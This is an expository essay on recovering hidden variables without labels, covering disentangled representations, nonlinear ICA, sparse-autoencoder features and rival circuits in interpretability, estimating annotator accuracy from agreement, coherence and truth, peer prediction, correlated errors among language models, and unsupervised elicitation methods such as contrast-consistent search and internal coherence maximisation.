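In the 2010s, many machine-learning researchers tried to recover hidden causes with neural networks. They wanted a *disentangled* representation, which describes an image by a few numbers that each track one real factor, such as an object's shape, size or position. They mostly used variational autoencoders, networks that compress each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. They added a term to the loss that encouraged the numbers to be independent.

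Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that hidden causes can't be recovered from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, but the joint distribution stays the same. One way is to turn each factor into a Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the Gaussians, and then reverse the percentile matching. A network that unscrambles the new factors before drawing the image produces the same images as the original network.

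Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six strengths of the extra term and 50 random seeds (which set, among other things, a network's starting point). They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in scores. The method and the strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Differences between seeds were large enough that a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting.

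The lucky runs would have been hard to identify without labels. Scores that needed no labels, such as how well a model reconstructed its images, had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried using labels from one set of images to choose settings for another. With the same images and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with different images, and to 54.9% when the measure was different too.

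The theorem doesn't prove that unidentifiable factors caused the differences between random seeds, since some runs may have trained badly. The experiment also used one network design and a fixed range of regularization strengths, so better settings may exist. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures don't always identify the same representations as disentangled.

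### Observing something that changes the causes

Before Locatello and colleagues published their theorem, other researchers had begun to prove that extra information can make the causes identifiable, even under nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen and colleagues think the first such proof for general mixing functions came in 2014. It required each cause to have its own pattern of correlation over time. The two Gaussian causes show how extra information can help. Suppose that in a second period the variance of s₂ rises to 4, while the measurements still equal s₁ + s₂ and s₂ − s₁. The correlation between the measurements then rises from zero to 0.6. If each measurement had its own independent cause, the correlation would have stayed at zero. An observer who knows which period each observation came from can therefore reject the separate-cause account without ever seeing a cause.

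The variances must change by different factors. If both had risen to 4, the correlation would still be zero and the observer would have learned nothing about the angle.

Earlier papers applied this idea to nonlinear mixing, and *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends it to noisy data and to models with fewer causes than measurements. The observer must see an auxiliary variable u alongside the data, such as the time, a class label or the country the measurements came from. The causes must be independent of each other at each value of u, and their distributions must change with u. The mixing function must stay the same and never turn two different sets of causes into the same data.

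If there are n causes, and u changes k features of each one's distribution, the theorem also requires n × k + 1 different values of u. Five causes whose means and variances both change would need 11 values. The changes must differ enough that none is a combination of the others.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch an earlier proof that shows why this works. The log-probability of an observation includes a term for how much the mixing function stretches or squeezes the space around that observation. This term is the same for every value of u, so subtracting the log-probability at one value from the log-probability at another removes it. That leaves a weighted sum with one term for each cause. Enough values of u give enough equations to solve for these terms up to a linear mixture, which the observer can usually undo.

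The observer still recovers the causes in no particular order, and may recover some function of each cause instead of the cause itself. In the simplest models, for example, they recover only its square, so they cannot tell whether the cause was positive or negative. If the causes are Gaussian and only their means change, the rotation problem remains, because the observer can rotate the means along with the causes.

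Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five causes and 40 time segments of 1,000 observations each. The average correlation between the true causes and the recovered ones was above 0.95, while three standard autoencoders failed to recover the causes. The simulation was designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the standard autoencoders didn't receive the segment labels. Khemakhem and colleagues also published a proof for discrete data, but later found an error and withdrew the claim.

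### Could the data refute the assumption?

An assumption that makes the causes identifiable may be false, and the data can't always reveal this. One such assumption is that the same linear mixing holds in both periods. Two measurements have two variances and one covariance in each period, or six numbers in total. The model also has six adjustable numbers: four mixing coefficients and the causes' two variances in the second period, with their variances in the first set to 1 by convention. It can fit any two periods perfectly, so the observer will get an answer even if someone moved the microphones between recordings.

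A third period adds three numbers but only two new unknowns, so the data can now contradict the model. More generally, an observer can test the model with any environments beyond those needed for identification. Time series offer similar checks. If the causes are independent, each must also be independent of the other's past values, which adds a constraint for every time lag.

*Sparsity*, the assumption that each cause affects only a few measurements, is harder to test. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite work that uses it to identify causes under nonlinear mixing. In the first Gaussian example, an observer who assumed sparsity would wrongly choose the separate-cause account, because each cause in that account affects only one measurement, and more data of the same kind would never reveal the mistake.

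With more measurements, sparsity makes predictions that the data could refute. For example, if each of ten measurements depends on only one of two independent causes, then measurements with different causes must be uncorrelated. But even if a sparse account fits perfectly, rotating its Gaussian causes gives an account that isn't sparse and fits just as well. So the data can show that no sparse account works, but not that the true account is sparse.

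Another proposal assumes that the mixing function is made of flat pieces joined together, as in many neural networks. Finite data can hardly refute this assumption, because enough flat pieces can approximate any smooth function as closely as needed.

### Features inside neural networks

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out how a trained network computes its answers. They can read every number inside the network, but they still have to decide which combinations are meaningful. A common tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes the network's internal state at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that learning such a dictionary is very similar to independent component analysis, but with noise and more components than measurements.

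In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In one test on the language model Llama 3 8B, each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds. Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine of the angle between them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, requires a cosine above 0.7 for a match, or an angle below about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so this is a closer match than it sounds.

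*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that change from seed to seed lie within lower-dimensional subspaces that different seeds do reproduce, so they are not just noise. In a synthetic example with known features, the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features. Similarly, an observer can find the plane of the two Gaussian causes but not their directions within it. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's state and predict its output, so the ambiguity mostly affected features that mattered little individually.

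### Rival explanations of one network

A feature is only part of an explanation, so researchers also look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual standards for a good explanation ever narrow the candidates to one. It uses networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

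Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

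Méloux and colleagues also chose an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether neurons carry out a step of an algorithm, researchers change those neurons' activity and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed this test perfectly, with each algorithm passing in at least one place.

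As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not make the interpretation unique. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

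These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a spare neuron. That objection doesn't apply to the two different algorithms that both passed. The results also depend on the tests used, and a stricter test might exclude many of the rivals. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, and in their experiments several explanations remained after doing so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps the two simplest explanations, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

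Researchers have since found alternative circuits for the same task in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits with different structures that did the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

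### Explanations that are useful but not unique

Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it, because adding a given direction to the network's internal state has the same effect whether that direction is one real feature or a mixture of two. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating the features they found as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions.

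Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this point. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that changing a network's activity can switch on dormant pathways, giving a false picture of how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that their explanations could still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. Both could be right, since an explanation can be useful for controlling a network without describing how it normally works.

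*PhysSAE* (2026) offers some support for the pragmatic view. In networks trained to solve physics equations, features from different sparse autoencoders matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, but the measured localisation of their causal effects stayed stable. However, this stability was across separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that different dictionaries for the same network would support the same conclusions.

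A useful explanation can also fail when someone uses it for something new. The separate-cause account predicted the first period perfectly but did not predict the correlation of 0.6 in the second. Likewise, if two circuits in a network can each do a task alone, someone who knows of only one may expect deleting it to stop the behaviour, but the other circuit may still produce it.

Rival circuits may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to analyse a model and found that the resulting circuits did not all function alike. It also considers companies submitting such explanations to regulators. If a regulator wants to know whether a model used an applicant's postcode, the explanations can differ in other ways, but they must all give the same answer to that question.

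## Inferring accuracy from agreement between sources

Suppose several doctors read the same X-rays and sometimes disagree, and nobody ever finds out which patients had the disease. The correct diagnosis and each doctor's accuracy are then latent variables. Their pattern of agreement can still reveal how accurate each doctor is, provided the doctors make their mistakes independently.

### Grading without an answer key

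Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model for estimating observers' error rates from medical records. When the possible answers are yes and no, each annotator (a person or program that labels items) has one probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and another when the truth is no. The usual form of the model assumes that errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once an item's true answer is known, one annotator's label gives no further information about another's.

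Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps. According to the software documentation of Toloka, a data-labelling company, one step uses the current estimates of the error rates to calculate the probability that each possible answer to an item is the true one. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

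Whether the labels determine the error rates depends on the number of annotators. With two annotators there are five unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is yes, and two probabilities for each annotator. The labels come in four combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they give only three independent numbers. With three annotators there are seven unknowns and eight combinations, which give seven independent numbers.

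Having as many independent frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites an example with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same frequencies.

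A theorem by Joseph Kruskal shows that three annotators are enough in the yes-or-no case. If the true answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", and each annotator's labels depend at least slightly on the truth, the frequencies determine all seven unknowns, except that "yes" and "no" could be swapped in the hidden truth. An annotator who labels by coin toss adds no information, so the observer is left with only two useful annotators.

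Allman and colleagues extended this result to more annotators by dividing them into three groups and treating each group as a single annotator. With yes-or-no labels, five annotators are enough for three or four hidden classes, and seven are enough for up to eight. These results hold for almost all values of the unknowns and assume that the observer knows the number of classes.

### Three doctors

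The calculation is simple if half the patients have the disease and each doctor is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients. A doctor scores +1 for each correct diagnosis and −1 for each wrong one, and b is the doctor's average score. This average equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a doctor who is right 90% of the time has a b of 0.8.

Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the product of their scores is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average of this product is the correlation between their answers. If their errors are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

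correlation of A and B = b(A) × b(B)

Suppose the observer finds the following:

| Doctors | How often they agree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two correlations that involve A and dividing by the third cancels out B and C:

b(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So b(A) is 0.8, which makes b(B) 0.6 and b(C) 0.4. The doctors' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. If we had only A and B, their correlation of 0.48 would also have fitted accuracies of 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%.

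The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. The accuracies would then be 10%, 20% and 30%, and every pair of doctors would agree exactly as often as before. The assumption that most doctors do better than chance rules this out. The assumption also works if one doctor does worse than chance. If C were right only 30% of the time, C's answers would correlate negatively with those of A and B. Either C or both A and B would then be doing worse than chance, and the assumption implies that it is C. If most of the doctors have learned to read the X-rays backwards, the assumption is false and leads to the wrong answer.

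The observer can use the grades to combine conflicting answers. Suppose A diagnoses the disease and B and C don't. The probability that A is right and the others are wrong is proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the probability that A is wrong and the others are right is proportional to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The patient therefore has a 49% chance of having the disease, although the doctors voted two to one against it.

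The grades are hard to estimate when one source is only slightly better than chance. If C were right 51% of the time, its correlations with A and B would be 0.016 and 0.012. The observer would need about 7,000 X-rays to reduce the typical random error in a correlation to 0.012.

### Two doctors who copy each other

Now suppose B and C are each 80% accurate but always give the same answer, because one copies the other. A works independently and is 90% accurate. A's correlation with each of them is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and B's correlation with C is 1. The formula then gives

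b(A)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.2304

so b(A) is 0.48 and b(B) and b(C) are both 1. The copiers get a grade of 100%, and the best doctor gets 74%.

The EM algorithm makes the same mistake immediately if it starts from the majority answer. B and C always form the majority, so it estimates that they are always right and that A is right 74% of the time. The next step treats B and C's answers as certain, so the estimates never change.

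More X-rays wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because two perfect doctors and one who is 74% accurate would produce exactly the same pattern of answers.

Adding a fourth doctor, D, who is independent and 70% accurate, would reveal that the doctors' errors are not all independent. If they were, multiplying the correlation of A and B by that of C and D would give the product of all four b's, and so would any other way of dividing the doctors into pairs. Here, the product is 0.115 when A is paired with B or with C, but 0.32 when A is paired with D. This doesn't show which doctors share errors, though. B and C may be copying, or they may be perfect while A and D make the same mistakes. In general, an observer who allows any pattern of shared errors can treat any one source as perfect and attribute every disagreement to errors by the others. Independence rules out such explanations, so the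 observer needs some outside reason to believe in it, such as knowing that the doctors work in different hospitals.

Sources can also share errors without communicating. Suppose every doctor reads the easy half of the X-rays correctly, and each is independently right 60% of the time on the hard half. Each doctor's accuracy is 80%, which would give a correlation of 0.36 if their errors were independent across all the X-rays. The actual correlation is 0.52 because the doctors all do well on the same X-rays, so the formula overestimates each doctor's accuracy as 86%.

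### Is agreement evidence of truth?

Philosophers have debated the more general question of whether beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Coherentists hold that they are, but an old objection is that many incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent. The doctors' grades are an example, since reversing every diagnosis leaves their agreement unchanged.

In 1946, C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, but their agreement would be very unlikely if the story were false, because the witnesses could have told many different false stories.

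Suppose a crime has 1,000 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names someone else at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it is 10%. If two independent witnesses name him, it is 92.5%, and if three do, it is 99.9%.

Lewis saw that agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the sources are independent. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes him saying that unreliable reporters could otherwise serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". Shared errors can even make agreement count against a story. If two witnesses, when mistaken, named the same innocent person 60% of the time, perhaps because he looked suspicious, their agreement on John would lower the probability that he did it from 10% to 2%.

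Lewis also thought that each report needed some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would show that they were telling the truth even if no report had any credibility alone. Olsson proved BonJour wrong under the standard definition of independence. If a witness is exactly as likely to name John when he is innocent as when he is guilty, the report multiplies the odds of his guilt by 1, so even a hundred such independent reports leave the odds unchanged.

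Michael Huemer, who had given an earlier version of this proof, later rejected its definition of independence. The conclusion can fail under a different definition. Suppose two witnesses each say yes half the time whether or not the claim is true, but always match each other when it is true and answer separately when it is false. Neither report is evidence on its own, but two yeses double the odds that the claim is true. An observer would still need some reason to think the witnesses behave this way.

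### Why no score for coherence tracks truth

Even if agreement between credible, independent sources is evidence, it doesn't follow that a more coherent set of claims is always more likely to be true. In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure of coherence based on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee this.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give an example with two sets of three claims, each claim reported by a different independent source. Let x be the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. A lower x means a more reliable source. If aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, then after hearing all three reports

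P(all true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

| | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three are true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports from good sources (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports from poor sources (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

Good sources seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false. That is less likely in T, so a measure that ranks S as more coherent gives the wrong order for good sources. Poor sources make two mistakes more often, and T has a much higher prior probability of two false claims, so a measure that ranks T as more coherent gives the wrong order for poor sources. The problem doesn't arise for pairs of claims with the same prior probability of both being true.

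Olsson proved a related theorem in 2005 that applies even when two witnesses make the same claim. Suppose each witness is either fully reliable or a guesser, and a guesser makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior. If each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, their agreement raises the probability of one claim from 10% to 33%, and of another from 50% to 60%. If each has a 50% chance of being reliable, the same claims end at 93% and 90%, so the claim with the lower prior becomes the more probable one. A measure that ranks either agreement as more coherent will therefore be wrong at one of these two levels of reliability. The different priors, rather than coherence, could explain this reversal, but Bovens and Hartmann's example avoids that objection because the prior probability that all the claims are true is the same for both sets.

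*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, 2025) surveys the replies. Staffan Angere used computer simulations to argue that, under almost all the established measures of coherence, greater coherence usually goes with a higher probability of truth. Huemer rejects the definition of independence. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence.

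Agreement between Lewis's witnesses still raises the probability of their story, so the theorems don't refute his argument. But they show that a single coherence score discards information an observer needs, such as how reliable the sources are. Dawid and Skene's method estimates that reliability from the whole pattern of answers, so it depends heavily on the sources making independent errors.

### Using predictions about other people

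The sources discussed so far have had no reason to lie. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses payments to encourage honest reports even when nobody can check them.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reviewer independently gets the right impression 80% of the time. A reviewer with a good impression should expect another reviewer to have a good impression 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a reviewer with a bad impression should expect this 32% of the time. The organiser turns each report into the corresponding forecast and pays the reviewer according to how well it predicts another reviewer's report. If the payment falls with the squared error of the forecast, a reviewer with a good impression expects a squared error of 0.22 from reporting it honestly and 0.35 from lying.

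This assumes the other reviewers are honest. If everyone always wrote "good", nobody would gain by being the first to stop. The organiser must also know the 80% figure and how common good products are.

With Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004), the organiser doesn't need to know these figures. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so answers that are more common than people predicted score higher. People can also earn points for accurate predictions.

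Suppose 60% of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 80% to say so. The other 40% say Canberra, but expect 65% to say Sydney. Sydney's share is 60% against a predicted 74%, so it scores −0.20. Canberra's is 40% against a predicted 25%, so it scores 0.47. The minority answer scores higher because people who know the truth also know that the wrong answer is common.

Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy for someone who uses Bayes' theorem to predict other people's answers and believes that those people are all honest. The proof assumes that people start from the same prior and differ only in what they have learned since. Honest answers may still be false. If 10% of people say that the Moon landings were fake and the predictions average 5%, that answer scores 0.69.

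### Language models make the same mistakes

People who ask several language models the same question often treat agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent different models' errors are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

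On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

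Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they miss questions independently and choose wrong options at random, 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. This rises to 3.6% if they choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss, and to 13% if they also miss exactly the same questions.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might well choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly will agree, and their agreement will count as a shared error. This would affect accurate models most.

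Shared errors also distort grading when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues graded models using leading models' answers as the key, then compared the results with the true grades. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, much as the formula underrated doctor A.

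*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. The study concludes that no method of combining the answers without labels can recover the models' collective knowledge. This conclusion goes beyond its evidence, which concerns majority voting. A method that gave more weight to more accurate models might do better, but if it estimated accuracy from agreement, it could favour the models that share the most errors.

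Letting models consult each other may spread these errors. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) models how an LLM responds to wrong answers from an outside source. For a given error rate, the most harmful source is one whose errors match the wrong answer the LLM already finds most plausible. Such a source makes the LLM more likely to adopt the mistake, and the resulting agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth.

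## Finding what a language model holds true without labels

Several language models may agree because they share the same errors. An observer can instead study a single model, either by comparing its answers to many questions or by examining the numbers it computes while reading the questions. Those numbers might reveal more than the model's output, because a model that has learned to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even when its internal computations distinguish the misconception from the truth.

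*Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a language model to give its most accurate answers without using correct labels. The methods usually look for highly coherent answers. But coherent answers can be false, just as witnesses can tell a coherent story that is false, so relying on these methods requires some reason to expect a model's most coherent answers to be accurate.

### Opposite answers to the same question

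*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then runs the model on both statements and records the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing them.

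The activations for the two statements differ both because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No" and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. A *probe* then converts a weighted sum of a statement's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the statement is true.

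If the probe gives p⁺ to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ to the "No" statement, the loss for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Neither term is enough alone:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
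| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the average loss over all questions. It never uses correct answers or the model's own output.

Burns and colleagues tested this on ten sets of questions. Across five models, the probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly and correcting for any lean towards one answer gave 67.2%. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%.

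In another test, Burns and colleagues began each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held the right answer even when the output was wrong. But they found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the output, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers in it.

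The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's answers means "yes". Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ for every question reverses every answer and leaves the loss unchanged, just as reversing every diagnosis left the doctors' agreement unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both versions against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy, so a probe that was wrong 70% of the time would have counted as 70% accurate.

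They suggest that claims joined by "and" could show, without labels, whether a probe's answers are reversed. If half of all claims are true, two unrelated claims are both true a quarter of the time. A probe with its answers the right way round should therefore classify about a quarter of such joint claims as true, and a reversed probe about three quarters.

### Any yes-or-no property fits perfectly

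Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss does not single out the truth. Any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can also give the lowest possible loss, which is zero. If p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 for questions with the property, and the other way round for questions without it, the loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0.

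With n questions, 2ⁿ labellings therefore fit perfectly. That is 1,024 for ten questions and about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ for 600, the size of a typical training set in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Only one labelling answers every question correctly. The loss treats each question separately, so each answer can be reversed alone, unlike the doctors' diagnoses, which could only be reversed all together.

Imperfect probes have the same problem. Changing a question's probabilities from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8) reverses the answer without changing the loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly corrected version of the loss.

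These proofs assume that the probe can give any answer to any question, whereas a real probe can only take a weighted sum of activations. But a sum with more weights than there are training statements can usually still fit almost any labelling of them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that something other than the loss must determine which property training finds, though they don't claim that training will find an arbitrary one. As with any set of solutions that have equal loss, the deciding factor could be the starting point, the training method or the way the prompts are written. They suspect that training usually finds the property that is most prominent in the activations.

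To test this, they had a probe on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word.

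A more realistic version described someone called Alice as an expert on film reviews and added her opinion of each one, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. This doesn't prove that they had found a representation of Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe that only checked whether Alice's word matched the last word of the statement would give the same answers.

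In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She was always right except about companies, where she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but did relatively well on other topics.

These distractions were artificial, and the probes did well on the ordinary film-review prompts. Truth may be the most prominent difference between the two statements in an ordinary pair. If so, the probes succeed more because of the paired statements than because of the loss. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. It reached 70.1%, about one percentage point less than contrast-consistent search.

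Ordinary changes to a prompt's wording can also affect the result. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes for Chinchilla more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. The differences were less systematic for other models. An observer without labels would have no principled way to choose between these prompts.

The original method removes the most prominent difference in the activations, which is between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be between true and false statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting a separate average from each. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form two clusters, this should remove much of the difference between them. It is less clear how it would help with a distraction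 that doesn't produce separate clusters.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency conditions to exclude distractions like "Banana", but not the beliefs of people a model can simulate, since these can be consistent too. In an earlier essay, Burns suggested that there would be only a few such alternatives, so someone could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of many groups.

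### Making each answer predictable from the others

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, link the questions to each other. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

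Here xᵢ is an example, such as a question with a proposed answer, and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". To calculate each probability, the method puts the other labelled examples in a prompt, adds xᵢ, and reads off the probability the model gives yᵢ as the next word. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair says that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and the other says that cheating on a programming test is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them combine honesty with cheating or lying with correct code, so they don't follow any single concept of harmlessness. The other two are consistent, with one favouring honesty and correct code and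 the other favouring lying and cheating. The model gives a higher probability to the first of these because it has learned from its training text how people use the word "harmless". The method can therefore avoid the symmetry that contrast-consistent search left unresolved.

Predictability alone can favour giving every example the same label, since each label is then easy to guess from the rest. The contradiction count is meant to prevent this. For comparisons of two replies, A and B, the rule is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". For factual questions, the rule is that two different answers can't both be true. This second rule still allows every answer to be labelled "False", but Wen and colleagues found that TruthfulQA examples rarely all got the same label, even without the rule. On comparisons, this almost always happened without the rule.

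No computer could check all the possible labellings of a couple of thousand examples, so the method searches for a good one:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model makes most probable given the others.
3. It repairs contradictions by taking a contradictory pair, trying every consistent combination of labels for it, and choosing the one with the highest score.
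4. If the new set of labels has a higher score than the old one, it keeps the new set. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise goes back.

The search then repeats steps 2 to 4. T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start but only a 2% chance at that point. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. The repair in step 3 comes before the scoring so that one correct new label can overturn several wrong ones.

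Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels that the search produced and compared them with models trained on reference labels:

| Task | Reference labels | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
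| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

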